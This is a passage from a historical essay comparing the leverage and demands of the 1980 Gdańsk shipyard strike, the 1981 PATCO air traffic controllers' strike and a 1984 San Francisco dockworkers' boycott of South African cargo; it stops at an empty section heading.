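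Lech Wałęsa, an electrician the yard had dismissed in 1976, climbed over the wall later that morning and became the strike's leader. The strikers now wanted both dismissed workers back, a pay rise of 2,000 złoty (roughly a third of an average monthly wage), family allowances as high as the police's, a promise of no reprisals, and a monument to the workers soldiers had shot outside the yard in December 1970. Apart from the monument, these demands served the yard workers' own interests.

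Klemens Gniech, the yard's director, quickly agreed to take back Walentynowicz and Wałęsa and accepted the monument in principle, but he resisted on pay. In July, by contrast, the authorities had usually granted pay demands and refused political ones. The historian Jerzy Holzer, whom Harris cites, thinks Gniech resisted because the yard's workers were asking for much more money than other strikers had received.

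On Friday Gniech asked each department to discuss a smaller rise separately. Wałęsa let them discuss it but insisted that the strike committee would decide, and only one department accepted. On Saturday the departments' delegates announced their positions over the yard's loudspeakers, and most said they would settle for 1,500 złoty. Gniech agreed, provided that everyone left the yard and returned to work on Monday. The delegates got a signed guarantee of safety from the regional Party secretary. At three o'clock Wałęsa declared the strike over.

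The strikers had won three-quarters of the rise they wanted, and some workers outside the meeting were still shouting for the full 2,000. So some of those who later stayed may have been holding out for more money as well as supporting other strikers.

### Saturday afternoon at the gates

By then many other workplaces in the area were on strike, including the bus and tram company, a repair yard, the electrical works Elmor, and the Paris Commune Shipyard in nearby Gdynia. They had no settlement and had relied on the Lenin Shipyard for protection. Henryka Krzywonos, who represented the transport workers, shouted that they would be lost if the shipyard abandoned them. "Buses can't face tanks!" she said. Her fear was reasonable, since the Interior Ministry set up a staff that day to direct an operation against the strikes.

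People in the crowd turned on the workers who were leaving, and somebody painted "Traitor" on a wall. Krzywonos and Walentynowicz tried to turn the workers back, along with Alina Pienkowska, a nurse at the yard's hospital, and Ewa Ossowska, an activist in the Young Poland Movement. Management had switched off the loudspeakers inside the yard, so Pienkowska climbed on a barrel to make herself heard. Wałęsa changed his mind and announced a solidarity strike. The secret police reported that he did so under pressure from the other activists.

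Gniech meanwhile announced through a megaphone that anyone who stayed in the yard after eight that evening would not get the rise. The separate settlement therefore gave each worker an unusually direct incentive to leave. Only a few hundred stayed, out of a workforce of up to 18,000.

Accounts of the strike often leave out how few workers stayed to continue it. Labour Focus on Eastern Europe's *Polish Trade Unions* (1980), a special issue of a British socialist journal, contains two versions of what happened. Its introductory chronicle says that a mass meeting rejected the deal. But the strikers' own bulletin, translated in the same issue, says that Wałęsa called off the strike after a majority vote and that most workers left. The bulletin's version is more credible, because the strikers had no reason to make the workforce look less committed.

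The larger decision came on Monday 18 August, when the day shift returned. A plane dropped leaflets calling for a return to work, Gniech repeated the appeal over the radio system every few minutes, and some departments did start work. Wałęsa and others went to the gates and through the departments asking people to join, and the yard was soon on strike again. The workers were now risking a pay rise they had already won, though they may not have felt sure of it, because according to the bulletin management had been refusing to put it in writing. Nobody held a secret ballot, so we can't know how many joined out of solidarity, how many because they distrusted management, and how many because they didn't want to be seen working.

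### One committee for every workplace

On Saturday night delegates from more than twenty workplaces met in the yard and set up the Inter-Enterprise Strike Committee, usually known by its Polish initials, MKS. Every workplace that joined had to accept the whole list of common demands. Only the committee could negotiate for the workplaces and call off the strike, and it would continue afterwards to make sure the government kept its promises.

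The committee represented 40 workplaces on Monday morning, 156 by that evening, 304 by Wednesday and more than 600 by 28 August. This growth reduced the danger that Krzywonos had described. A bus depot that struck alone was easy to punish, but one of several hundred workplaces on strike was much harder to single out, so each new member made it safer for the next to join.

The government tried to bypass the committee. On 19 August Tadeusz Pyka, a deputy prime minister, opened talks with 17 workplaces that already belonged to the committee, including the repair yard. According to the bulletin, some of these delegations consisted of managers and local Party secretaries. Pyka offered large concessions, but the workers made their delegates break off the talks the next day, and the government replaced him. The committee then declared that no workplace should negotiate separately over demands common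 to all workers. Pyka's successor, Mieczysław Jagielski, also tried talking to one industry at a time before he accepted the committee as his negotiating partner on 22 August.

The committee's main demand and its broadcast talks also made it hard for anyone to settle alone. The most important demand was for independent unions, which could hardly exist in one factory while the police suppressed them everywhere else. Loudspeakers carried the main talks with Jagielski to the workers in the yard, so the leaders could not easily agree to something in private and present it as a victory. Iranian strikers in Abadan and Ahwaz had turned down pay offers in October 1978 without a national body to coordinate them. Most went back to work in November, after arrests and a pay rise, but struck again in December. In Gdańsk, by contrast, the government had to negotiate with the committee or fight several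 hundred workplaces at once.

### Sorting the 21 demands

*Demands of the striking crews of factory workers*, Polish Freedom's online edition of the list of demands, names six people who drafted it on the first night: Andrzej and Joanna Gwiazda, Bogdan Lis, Pienkowska, Wałęsa and Borusewicz. Only Pienkowska and Wałęsa worked at the Lenin Shipyard, and Wałęsa had only just got his job back. Harris dates the final version to the following night and finds that the first draft had 16 demands. That draft referred to an international convention on union rights, but only the final list openly called for free trade unions, which it made its first demand.

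The table sorts the demands by who would benefit. "Shared" demands would benefit workers in general, and often their families, pensioners or patients too. The numbers in brackets are from the original list.

| Class | Demands | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Independent unions (1); the right to strike, and safety for strikers and their supporters (2); free speech and publishing, and access to the media for all faiths (3); release of political prisoners, and reinstatement of dismissed workers and expelled students (4); news of the committee and its demands in the media (5); full information about the economic crisis and a public debate on reform (6); managers chosen for ability, and no privileges for the police and Party staff (12) | 7 |
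| Shared: pay and hours | 2,000 złoty more a month for every worker (8); pay that keeps up with prices (9); higher travel and separation allowances (20); free Saturdays (21) | 4 |
| Shared: food and prices | A full supply of food, with only surpluses exported (10); an end to higher "commercial" prices and sales for Western currency (11); ration coupons for meat (13) | 3 |
| Shared: pensions, care and housing | Earlier retirement (14); higher old pensions (15); better working conditions in the health service (16); nursery places (17); three years' paid maternity leave (18); shorter waits for flats (19) | 6 |
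| Sectional | Pay for the days on strike (7) | 1 |

That makes seven political demands, thirteen shared and one sectional. Holzer also counts seven as political. Some demands could fit more than one class. For example, the promise of safety in the second demand protected the strikers themselves.

Even the demand for a 2,000 złoty pay rise was broad in the sense used so far, because most of the people who would have received it were still at work. Poland had about 12 million wage earners, and at most about 700,000 people, or 6 per cent, were on strike at the end of August. The demand's breadth did not make it affordable, because higher pay for everyone could not put more meat in the shops and, with prices fixed, would probably have made the queues longer.

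The drafters also left out some demands. Borusewicz blocked a call to abolish censorship completely because he remembered that the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 after such reforms. The drafters dropped a demand for free elections for a similar reason. Many of the strikers may have wanted both, so the list shows what the drafters thought they could safely demand.

### What the government signed

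In the agreement of 31 August the government accepted new, self-governing unions outside the official union federation, with the MKS as their founding committee. It recognised the right to strike and promised no reprisals against strikers or their supporters. It also promised to introduce a bill within three months to limit censorship, to broadcast Sunday Mass on the radio, and to reinstate workers dismissed after the strikes of 1970 and 1976. Separately, Jagielski promised in writing to free the opposition activists the police had arrested during the strike.

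He was much vaguer about money. Instead of 2,000 złoty for everyone, the government promised gradual rises, especially for the lowest paid, and yearly increases in the lowest pensions as far as the country could afford. The strikers got their most political demand almost in full, but only promises on most of their economic ones.

In return, the committee stated that the new unions would respect the constitution, not act as a political party, and recognise the Party's "leading role" in the state. Delegates argued fiercely over that phrase because they feared it would destroy the unions' independence.

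They also asked whether the agreement covered the whole country or only the coast. The text left this unclear because it allowed the committee to found either a single union or a coastal one. A coastal union would have meant a separate settlement for a whole region. Delegates from across Poland resolved the question on 17 September, when they met in Gdańsk and founded one national union, Solidarity.

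### Who or what kept them out?

The killings of December 1970 shaped the way the workers struck in 1980. In 1970 they had marched into the streets, and soldiers had shot some of them beside the shipyard's second gate. When some of the crowd wanted to march on the Party's headquarters on 14 August 1980, the strikers stopped at the same gate, held a minute's silence and went back inside. The political scientist Roman Laba, in *The Roots of Solidarity* (1991), argues that workers on the Baltic coast had worked out the main features of the 1980 strikes by themselves in 1970 and 1971. They had occupied their workplaces, formed committees across factories and demanded independent unions before dissident intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) in 1976.

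In Szczecin, a port city further west, the strikers kept outsiders away and had little contact with the opposition. Even so, 22 of the 26 departments at the city's largest shipyard demanded either new unions or a reform of the old ones. This supports Laba's argument, but the Szczecin strike began on 18 August, four days after the one in Gdańsk, so the workers there may have heard what others were demanding.

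Memories of 1970 also discouraged people. Felski recalled that older workers had faced tanks and machine-gun fire, so the young had to start the strike. The workforce that remembered the killings best accepted the deal on 16 August and went home. Those memories explain why workers occupied the yard and why Krzywonos feared tanks, but they don't by themselves explain why a few hundred people stayed.

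The activists' involvement explains that better. Borusewicz, who planned the strike, belonged to both KOR and the Free Trade Unions of the Coast. Walentynowicz and Pienkowska were also in the Free Trade Unions, and the drafters of the 21 demands came from the same circle. KOR had only a couple of dozen members, but it supported *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), an underground paper with a print run of about 20,000 that had been calling for independent unions. KOR's best-known organiser, Jacek Kuroń, passed news of the strike to Western reporters from Warsaw. A day before anyone raised the issue in the talks, he announced that the strikers wanted political prisoners freed.

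This does not make the strike the work of intellectuals. Walentynowicz operated a crane, Pienkowska was a nurse, and Wałęsa was an electrician. Such people were important because they belonged among both workers and intellectuals, but the debate over which group created Solidarity tends to place them in only one. The well-known Warsaw academics and editors who advised the strikers began to arrive on 22 August, after the committee had adopted its demands. They helped negotiate the agreement, but they cannot have inspired the decision to continue the strike.

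Religion gave the strikers courage and shared symbols, such as the pictures of the Pope on the shipyard gate, but most of the Church's leaders would have preferred an early compromise. Thousands of people attended Mass at the yard on Sunday 17 August, which seems to have raised morale when the strike was at its weakest. Yet Father Henryk Jankowski, who celebrated the Mass, reportedly questioned whether a strike was still justified now that the workers had won their economic demands. In Gdynia, Father Hilary Jastak held a service against his bishop's wishes and openly supported the strikers. Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, the head of the Polish Church, appealed for calm on television on 26 August, but the strikes kept spreading.

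Finally, nearly all the strikers outside farming had the same employer. The state owned the shipyard and the bus company, set their workers' wages, fixed the price of meat and controlled the official unions. Gniech repeatedly had to say that he lacked the power to meet a demand, which directed the strikers' attention to the government. In a market economy, a shipbuilder and a bus driver would have had different employers with different profits, but in communist Poland they could easily see themselves as being on the same side of one dispute, as Soviet miners would in 1989.

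Yet the state had also been everyone's employer in July, when it bought off one workplace after another. Having the same employer made a joint strike possible, and the activists and the frightened workers from smaller workplaces brought about the decision to hold one on 16 August. Chance also mattered, because the yard might have been empty if the four women had reached the gates an hour later.

### How much leverage did the shipyard have?

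The shipyard had little purely economic leverage, since it stood at the end of the production chain. Its strength came from being the largest enterprise in northern Poland, from its workers' ability to lock themselves in, and from its reputation, as everyone in Gdańsk knew what had happened there in 1970. Foreign journalists could also reach the yard while the government was negotiating for badly needed Western loans. Harris argues that this debt made a violent crackdown riskier for the government.

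The deal of 16 August shows roughly what the Gdańsk yard could win for itself: 1,500 złoty, two jobs, a promise of safety and a memorial. Even these gains overstate the yard's own power, because other workplaces were also on strike by then. Over the weekend that followed, Gdynia's shipyard had more strikers than Gdańsk's, and Borusewicz later admitted that force against the strike would have succeeded at that stage.

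The strikers were able to win independent unions because the strike had spread. On 26 August the Interior Ministry proposed using force, but the Party leadership refused because too much of the country had stopped work. In the last days of the month coal miners in Upper Silesia joined the strike, threatening the coal exports that earned Poland much of its foreign currency. The government conceded the new unions and the right to strike on 30 August, when more than 700,000 people were on strike at about 750 workplaces. The Lenin Shipyard's 18,000 workers would have made up less than 3 per cent of the strikers, even if all of them had taken part.

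The shipyard workers therefore had a different kind of leverage from Iran's oil workers, who could cut off the state's income. They occupied a shipyard where other strikers could meet in relative safety, and if they had ended their strike, the others would have been easier to defeat.

### From martial law to the market

Solidarity had almost 10 million members by late 1981. It came close to being what Olson called an encompassing organisation, because so many Poles belonged to it that its members would suffer much of any damage it did to the economy. On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law. The authorities interned thousands of activists, troops broke the strikes that followed, and in October 1982 parliament dissolved the union. The strikers had enough leverage to win an agreement, but not enough to make the government keep it once the army was prepared to act.

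Solidarity survived underground. New strikes in 1988, at the Lenin Shipyard among other places, helped persuade the government to negotiate, and in April 1989 it legalised the union again. Solidarity's candidates won nearly every seat they could contest in the elections that June, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who had led the strikers' advisers in 1980, became prime minister. Majchrzak claims that none of this would have been possible without the 1980 shipyard strike. The strike mattered a great deal, but the regime also gave way because its economy was failing and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was no longer likely to intervene.

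In January 1990 Mazowiecki's government freed most prices, cut subsidies and taxed large pay rises in state firms. Average real wages fell by about a quarter that year, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to more than 16 per cent by the end of 1993. Workers in large state factories, where Solidarity had been strongest, were among those who lost most. In *The Defeat of Solidarity* (2005), the political scientist David Ost argues that the union's leaders had come to see workers' economic anger as a threat to the reforms and failed to represent it. Many workers then turned to nationalist politicians, who directed the anger at other targets.

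Solidarity's choices did not cause all of these losses. The last communist government had already announced in 1988 that it would close the Lenin Shipyard, and Polish industry soon lost much of its Soviet trade. The economy began to grow again in 1992. Ost's criticism still stands, because it concerns who spoke for the workers while they bore the losses. By then Solidarity had only about 2 million members, so it represented a far smaller share of workers than in 1981.

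The strikers did not ask for a market economy in any of their 21 demands. They wanted ration coupons, earlier retirement and an end to the shops' higher commercial prices, and in the agreement they accepted public ownership of industry. They won lasting rights to organise and to strike, for themselves and the wider public. But the Gdańsk shipyard went bankrupt in 1996, and many of those who had worked there in August 1980 lost their jobs in the market economy their strike had helped bring about.

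## Why did American air traffic controllers strike for themselves, and why did they lose?

On 3 August 1981, less than a year after the Gdańsk agreement, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. *Labor History*, a Labor Notes article from the time of the strike, describes a sympathiser who joined the picket line at Detroit's airport with a sign reading "Polish Solidarity American Style". The controllers' demands were narrower than Solidarity's, because they wanted more pay, shorter hours and better pensions for themselves. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed about 11,350 of them, while most airline flights went ahead. The main history of the strike is Joseph McCartin's *Collision Course* (2011), for which he interviewed more than 100 strikers as well as mediators and members of Reagan's administration.

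### A union for controllers only

Controllers guide planes by radio from airport towers and radar rooms. Safety was among the concerns that first led them to organise. Jack Maher and Mike Rock began organising their fellow controllers after two airliners collided over New York in December 1960, killing 134 people. Maher had directed one of the planes shortly before the crash. Investigators found that a pilot had not followed instructions, but the two men saw the crash as proof that the radar was outdated and there were too few staff, as McCartin explained on the radio programme *The Diane Rehm Show* (2011).

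American air traffic controllers formed the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) in 1968. According to *Turbulence in the Tower*, Ed Magnuson's *Time* magazine report on the first week of the strike, they had felt ignored by their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), when they shared a union with many other kinds of federal workers. PATCO was the kind of craft union that Dunlop expected workers with scarce skills to form.

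Federal rules also shaped what PATCO fought for. A 1962 order by President John F. Kennedy let federal employees bargain through unions, but not over pay. Congress had banned federal strikes, but the ban looked weak. In 1970 about 3,000 controllers called in sick for some three weeks, and the FAA dismissed 52 people but later took back 46, according to EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike*. Postal workers struck illegally that year, kept their jobs and won the right to bargain over pay. McCartin counts 39 stoppages by federal workers between 1962 and 1981. The controllers had good reason to think that pressure worked and that the government would forgive it.

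### The offer they turned down

Robert Poli became PATCO's president in 1980, after militants pushed out his more cautious predecessor, John Leyden. He opened talks in February 1981 with 96 demands, or 97 by some counts. In *The Pressures of PATCO*, Pels (1995) sorts most of them into four groups, with seven on economic matters, two on hours, five on equipment and sixty on working conditions, including lighting and dress codes. When the talks stalled, Poli concentrated on pay, hours and pensions. Accounts of the government's June offer differ only in minor details.

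| | Terms in 1981 | PATCO's demand | Government's offer in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $20,462 to $49,229 a year, about $33,000 on average | $10,000 more for every controller, plus rises twice a year at one and a half times inflation | About $4,000 more, including the rise due to all federal staff; higher rates for night work and for instructors |
| Hours | Five days, 40 hours | Four days, 32 hours, with no cut in pay | 40 hours, with time and a half after 36; a guaranteed 30-minute lunch break |
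| Pensions | Half pay at age 50 after 20 years' service, or at any age after 25 years | 75 per cent of base pay after 20 years, at any age | No change, but more retraining for controllers who failed their medical checks |

The Reagan administration offered the controllers a pay rise in negotiations, which no administration had done for a federal union before. Congress would have had to legislate for all the economic benefits, according to the government's summary, held by the Reagan Library. According to the Claremont Review of Books review of *Collision Course*, the administration made the offer partly because it feared that a strike would cost the economy $150 million a day. The controllers' leverage had therefore won them something before the strike began.

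Poli had threatened to strike on 22 June, but he did not have the support of 80 per cent of controllers, which PATCO's rules required. He accepted the offer, but 95 per cent of the members voted against it.

McCartin (2011) argues that the offer PATCO rejected was both path-breaking and inadequate. Federal mediators saw it as a breakthrough, but controllers saw very little in it for them. Prices rose by 10.4 per cent in 1981, and inflation would have cancelled out nearly all of the promised pay rise (McCartin 2012). The offer also kept the 40-hour week, and according to Magnuson, controllers wanted shorter hours more than money. McCartin rejects the claims that controllers were simply greedy and that the administration had planned to trap them.

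When talks resumed on 31 July, PATCO said it had cut the cost of its demands to about $500 million. The FAA put the figure at $681 million, about 17 times the cost of the June settlement. That was about $29,000 for each of the country's 17,500 controllers by the union's figure and $39,000 by the FAA's, when the average controller earned $33,000. Neither side made further concessions before the strike.

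### An endorsement in place of allies

PATCO had expected better of Reagan. In October 1980 it became one of only four unions to endorse him for president, three days after he wrote to Poli promising modern equipment, adjustments to staffing and workdays, and "a spirit of cooperation". He did not promise a specific pay rise or number of hours.

Poli seems to have read more into the letter. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz report in *More Than a Labor Dispute* that John O'Donnell, president of the pilots' union, remembered Poli saying in May 1981 that he had a commitment from Reagan and that the strike would be short. An FAA supervisor who had helped found PATCO remembered hearing much the same from a union official. These are later memories from people who stayed outside the strike, so they may be unfair to Poli. But he had some reason for hope, because Reagan had once led a strike of film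 actors and, as governor of California, had signed a law that extended collective bargaining to local government workers. McCartin argues in *Collision Course*, as quoted in Rathke's *Turning Point*, that each side had an interest in believing what it wanted to about the bargain.

PATCO had made few allies, though it would have needed none for a private understanding with a president. It had not consulted the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, about the strike, which began while they were meeting in Chicago. Lane Kirkland, the federation's president, joined the pickets at O'Hare airport but left each union to decide what to do. The machinists, who serviced the planes, could reach their jobs at most airports without crossing a picket line, and they and the pilots kept working. Either group could have grounded most airlines within days. Magnuson reports that union leaders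 privately criticised Poli for calling an unpopular strike with so little warning and without asking for advice.

### How the planes kept flying

The controllers' position looked very strong. American airlines employed about 340,000 people, so each of the 13,000 strikers could in principle idle 26 airline workers. "The reality is, we are it," a controller in Houston told *Time*. The airlines did need controllers, but the strikers misjudged how long the FAA could manage with far fewer of them.

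Because the strike was illegal, the government could treat the strikers as having given up their jobs, and the courts could act at once. Judges jailed five local leaders, imposed fines of more than $1 million a day, and froze PATCO's strike fund of $3.5 million, about $270 per striker.

The FAA staffed the control rooms with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike, and several hundred military controllers. Most of the supervisors had once been controllers. EBSCO gives higher figures of more than 5,000 managers and supervisors and 3,225 non-strikers, but by either count the FAA had far fewer people than before.

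The FAA therefore reduced the amount of air traffic its controllers had to handle. Langhorne Bond, who had run the FAA under President Jimmy Carter, had already drawn up a plan for defeating a strike, and the agency revised it under Reagan. The agency ordered the 22 largest airports to halve their scheduled flights for at least a month and began closing up to 60 small towers. At busy airports such as O'Hare, arriving planes had to stay 20 miles apart instead of 5.

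The strike was losing its effect within days. By Magnuson's figures, 65 per cent of airline flights ran as scheduled on Monday, 67 per cent on Tuesday, 72 per cent on Wednesday and 83 per cent on Thursday. CineMontage's *40 Years On, Memories Linger of PATCO Strike That Grounded Labor* says roughly half of all traffic was cancelled on the first day, so the strike may have begun more strongly than Magnuson's figures suggest.

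The pilots' decision to fly was essential, because the supervisors in the towers needed planes to direct. The pilots' union also monitored safety from the start of the strike, and O'Donnell told passengers that it was safe to fly as long as the pilots kept flying. This probably reassured nervous travellers more than anything the government could say.

More than 45,000 people applied to the FAA's training school within four weeks. They could not direct planes that August, because the course took 17 to 21 weeks and graduates then needed long practice on the job. In July 1984 the FAA still had only 9,841 fully qualified controllers, compared with 13,133 before the strike, according to Smollett's *A Blank Check for Reagan*. So the strikers were right that nobody could quickly replace their skills. But the stand-ins could run a smaller service while the FAA trained new people, and it had plenty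 of applicants to choose from.

Officials had expected at least half of the strikers to return by Reagan's deadline, but only between 1,260 and 1,650 did. Like the shipyard director's offer in Gdańsk, the deadline let anyone who stopped striking keep something the others would lose. Almost nine in ten controllers stayed out. Some thought Reagan was bluffing, and some later said that colleagues had threatened them. Others, as McCartin describes on his blog, believed the strike was lost once Reagan had spoken but would not go back unless everyone did. They gave up their careers for one another, although their demands were still for controllers alone.

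### Were they striking for safety?

PATCO constantly pointed out that passengers benefit when controllers are rested and the radar works, and some of the evidence supported the union. In 1970 a government committee recommended much shorter hours, less compulsory overtime and better equipment, partly because it feared that low morale could endanger the public. The FAA carried out few of the recommendations. Pels adds that when the union complained of staffing below the FAA's own standards, the agency changed the standards. In 1979 Bond also ended a programme that let controllers and pilots report their mistakes without being punished, and they then reported fewer incidents. The union's complaint about this decision is its most convincing, because the programme helped prevent accidents and did not raise anyone's pay.

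PATCO's evidence on stress was weaker. Robert Rose led a five-year study for the FAA and found that the job was not uniquely stressful, although he and his colleagues blamed autocratic managers for much of the strain. PATCO claimed that 89 per cent of controllers left before normal retirement, but many had abused the rules on medical retirement, which made the figure hard to trust.

Poli's choices weakened the case further. He had started with five demands about equipment, but none was among the three he insisted on at the end. The 32-hour week is harder to classify, since tired controllers make mistakes. One test is whether the controllers would have accepted shorter hours for proportionately less pay, which would have made passengers just as safe. Smollett writes that the FAA was open to some reduction on those terms, while Magnuson reports that the controllers apparently were not. The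 test is harsh, because few people would take a pay cut to make strangers safer. Shorter hours also posed a practical problem, because cutting everyone's week by a fifth would have required a quarter more controllers to cover the same shifts, and the FAA would have needed years to train them.

The three main demands therefore served the controllers' own interests, although their concern for safety was genuine. PATCO had asked the FAA to spread flights more evenly through the day. The agency, which was also responsible for promoting air travel, resisted until it needed to break the strike, when it made the change part of its emergency plan. The lack of a major crash that August does not show that the controllers' warnings were wrong, because planes were fewer and further apart.

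Most Americans sided with Reagan. In a Gallup poll in mid-August, 59 per cent backed his dismissal of the strikers and 30 per cent did not. An earlier Gallup poll, taken on 6 and 7 August, found 52 per cent for the government and 29 per cent for the controllers. Even among union members, 49 per cent supported Reagan's actions.

Money was part of the reason. PATCO wanted a rise equal to nearly half the average federal worker's salary of $21,452. Poli put that demand first, made little effort to explain the issues to Congress and turned down a public relations firm's offer of help. Stress was a poor argument with people who found their own jobs stressful. The columnist Mike Royko wrote that many would like to pat the strikers on the back, "but their own hands are shaking too much".

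Most people also thought controllers should not be allowed to strike. Gallup put the share at 68 per cent, almost the same as for police officers and firefighters. This made the safety argument hard for PATCO to use, because stressing that lives depended on its members seemed to strengthen the case for forbidding them to strike.

### Narrow demands or replaceable labour?

PATCO might have lost because its narrow demands attracted so little support, or because the FAA could do without the strikers. The evidence for the second explanation is more direct, since planes visibly kept flying. If flights had stayed at half their usual number for months, the government would have found it much harder to refuse to negotiate.

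Yet the government could replace the controllers only because it was willing to pay the cost of doing so. Airlines estimated that they were losing $30 million to $35 million a day at first. Rathke puts the total cost of the strike at more than $2 billion, about 50 times the value of the June offer and three times the FAA's estimate of the cost of PATCO's last proposal. A company that had to cover such costs itself might well have settled.

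The effect of PATCO's narrow demands is harder to test, because nobody knows what would have happened if the union had asked for something else. An illegal strike can succeed with narrow demands. The postal workers of 1970 also wanted better pay for themselves, and they won, but there were about 300,000 of them. Broader demands might have changed few minds anyway, because most Americans opposed any strike by controllers.

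The demands may still have mattered by influencing whether pilots and machinists, whom the FAA could not have replaced with supervisors, joined the strike. McCartin says that other unions waited for those two groups to act first, and that federation leaders feared a call for sympathy strikes would divide their members. PATCO's main demands gave pilots no reason to risk a sympathy strike. A campaign to restore the reporting programme, which had protected both pilots and controllers, might have interested them more, though many already resented PATCO's slowdowns and might have flown regardless. On this evidence, PATCO lost more because the controllers could be replaced than because their demands were narrow, though the narrow demands may have helped the replacements to work undisturbed.

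### The cost to other workers

In October 1981 the Federal Labor Relations Authority stripped PATCO of its right to represent controllers. Reagan allowed the dismissed strikers to apply for other federal jobs that December, but they could not return to the FAA until President Bill Clinton lifted the ban in 1993. By 2006 the agency had rehired about 850 of them, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* (2021). The controllers who had stayed and the new recruits worked long weeks for years. In 1987 they formed another union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), over many of the same complaints. Controllers' pay later rose a great deal, and McCartin gives the strikers some of the credit.

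Private employers had long had the legal right to replace strikers permanently, but most people considered doing so unacceptable. After 1981, companies such as Phelps Dodge, Hormel and International Paper did so on a large scale. UTA Libraries cites a finding by Congress's audit office that 25 per cent of employers hired or threatened to hire replacements during strikes in 1989, up from 15 per cent in 1985. The United States had nearly 300 major strikes a year before the PATCO strike, but only five in 2009.

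The PATCO strike cannot explain all of that fall. The unionised share of the workforce had already dropped from 35 per cent in 1945 to 23 per cent in 1980, and strikes were becoming rarer too. McCartin calls the strike a catalyst of labour's decline, not its cause, in a passage from the book quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Air controllers strike and how it bent labor's lance* (2011). Even so, PATCO's defeat also hurt workers who would have gained nothing from its demands.

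### When unpaid controllers stayed at home

Controllers have since disrupted flights without striking. When Congress and the president fail to agree on spending, parts of the government shut down, and controllers must keep working without pay until the shutdown ends.

On 25 January 2019, the 35th day of a partial government shutdown, controllers missed a second pay packet. About ten absences at two radar centres, in Virginia and Florida, led the FAA to temporarily halt flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. President Donald Trump agreed that afternoon to reopen the government for three weeks. McCartin argued in the *Washington Post* the next day that the controllers had helped to end the shutdown, and that workers still had some power when public opinion was on their side. The controllers probably did help, but several Republican senators had broken with Trump the day before the flights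 were halted.

The 2025 government shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November. Absences grew after controllers missed a full pay packet in late October, and the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, by 4 per cent from 7 November and later by 6 per cent. Trump threatened to dock the pay of controllers who stayed away and proposed a $10,000 bonus for those who had not taken any time off.

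Not all of these absences were protests. NATCA told its members not to organise any stoppage, and some controllers took second jobs or could not afford childcare. Those who were protesting wanted wages they had already earned, a claim purely for themselves. Yet few people thought it unreasonable, and the airlines and passengers also wanted the shutdown to end. This suggests that the public does not always resent workers in strategic positions who make a narrow claim.

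The government could not easily use the methods of 1981 either. It would have had to prove that people who called in sick individually were acting together, and the FAA had no staff to spare. In 1981 Drew Lewis, Reagan's transportation secretary, claimed that the system had up to 3,000 more controllers than it needed, but by 2025 it had about 3,000 fewer than its target.

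## Why do dockworkers with similar leverage use it so differently?

Dockworkers allow a closer comparison than the Iranian, Polish and American strikers, because their work is much the same in every port and a stoppage soon leaves inland factories and shops short of goods. Yet in 1984 dockworkers in San Francisco refused to unload South African cargo to protest apartheid, while in 2024 dockworkers on the East Coast closed their ports over their own pay and jobs.

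These dockers belonged to two unions with a common origin. In 1934 the West Coast branches of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike together, against their national leaders' wishes. Six strikers died, two of them in San Francisco, where a general strike followed. The strikers won a single contract for the whole coast and control of the hiring halls, which assign the daily work. In 1937 most of these branches left to form the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), under a radical Australian-born docker, Harry Bridges. The ILA kept the East and Gulf Coasts.

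### Eleven days at Pier 80

The ILWU's San Francisco branch, Local 10, had a long record of refusing cargo for political reasons. *No Justice, No Ships Get Loaded* (Cole 2013), which compares dockers in San Francisco and Durban, South Africa, traces Local 10's protests against apartheid back to 1962. That December more than 100 members refused to cross a picket line beside a Dutch ship carrying South African asbestos, coffee and hemp.

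The campaign grew after South African police shot black students in Soweto in 1976. Leo Robinson, a black docker who had known little about South Africa until then, drafted a resolution that set up a support committee within Local 10. For years the committee showed dockers and other audiences *Last Grave at Dimbaza*, a documentary filmed secretly in South Africa.

About 400 members watched the film at a union meeting in late 1984, soon after the South African authorities arrested a group of unionized black miners. Howard Keylor, another docker, proposed boycotting the next ship carrying South African cargo. Robinson amended the motion so that members would unload everything except the South African goods. According to FoundSF's *Bay Area Longshore Workers Fought Against Apartheid*, the members approved the amended motion unanimously.

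The *Nedlloyd Kimberley* arrived at Pier 80 on 24 November. A shipping clerk had told the organisers it was coming, and a dispatcher at the hiring hall sent dockers who supported the plan to leave its South African cargo on board. The clerk supervising the unloading pointed out which goods were South African. After about two hours only those goods remained, and the dockers left the ship. People's World, a left-wing newspaper, reports that every later crew also refused to unload them. Bacon (2008), in *Bay Area Free South Africa Labor Committee*, names seven organisers and estimates there were perhaps a dozen more, so about 20 people prepared an action that needed hundreds to take part.

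Hundreds of supporters picketed the pier each day. The pickets could have given the dockers a legal excuse not to work, because their contract let them refuse if reaching a ship put their health or safety at risk. Local 10 had used this clause in a boycott of the same ship in 1977. *Community picket lines and social movement unionism on the U.S. docks, 2014–2021* (Fox-Hodess and Ziadah, 2025) shows that activists and dockers have continued to use such pickets, which let dockers stay out without calling a strike. In 1984, however, the members had voted for the boycott in advance, so they openly broke their contract.

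The employers won an injunction, and the dockers unloaded the cargo after eleven days. The injunction continued to restrain them. When another ship brought South African goods to Pier 80 in March 1986, police arrested 57 of 150 demonstrators and the dockers then unloaded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986). A leaflet later republished by the Bolshevik Tendency (2020), a small Trotskyist group, accused union officials of using the 1984 injunction as an excuse not to boycott the ship.

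The boycott was clearly for a broad cause, since its intended beneficiaries lived on another continent. Each docker probably lost little pay, because the hiring hall kept sending new crews, but the stoppage was illegal and exposed them to fines and dismissal. It did very little direct harm to South Africa and mattered more as publicity. Nelson Mandela thanked Local 10 when he spoke in Oakland in 1990. Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, but campaigners across the United States had pressed for them, and nobody can say how much the dockers contributed.

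### Three days in October

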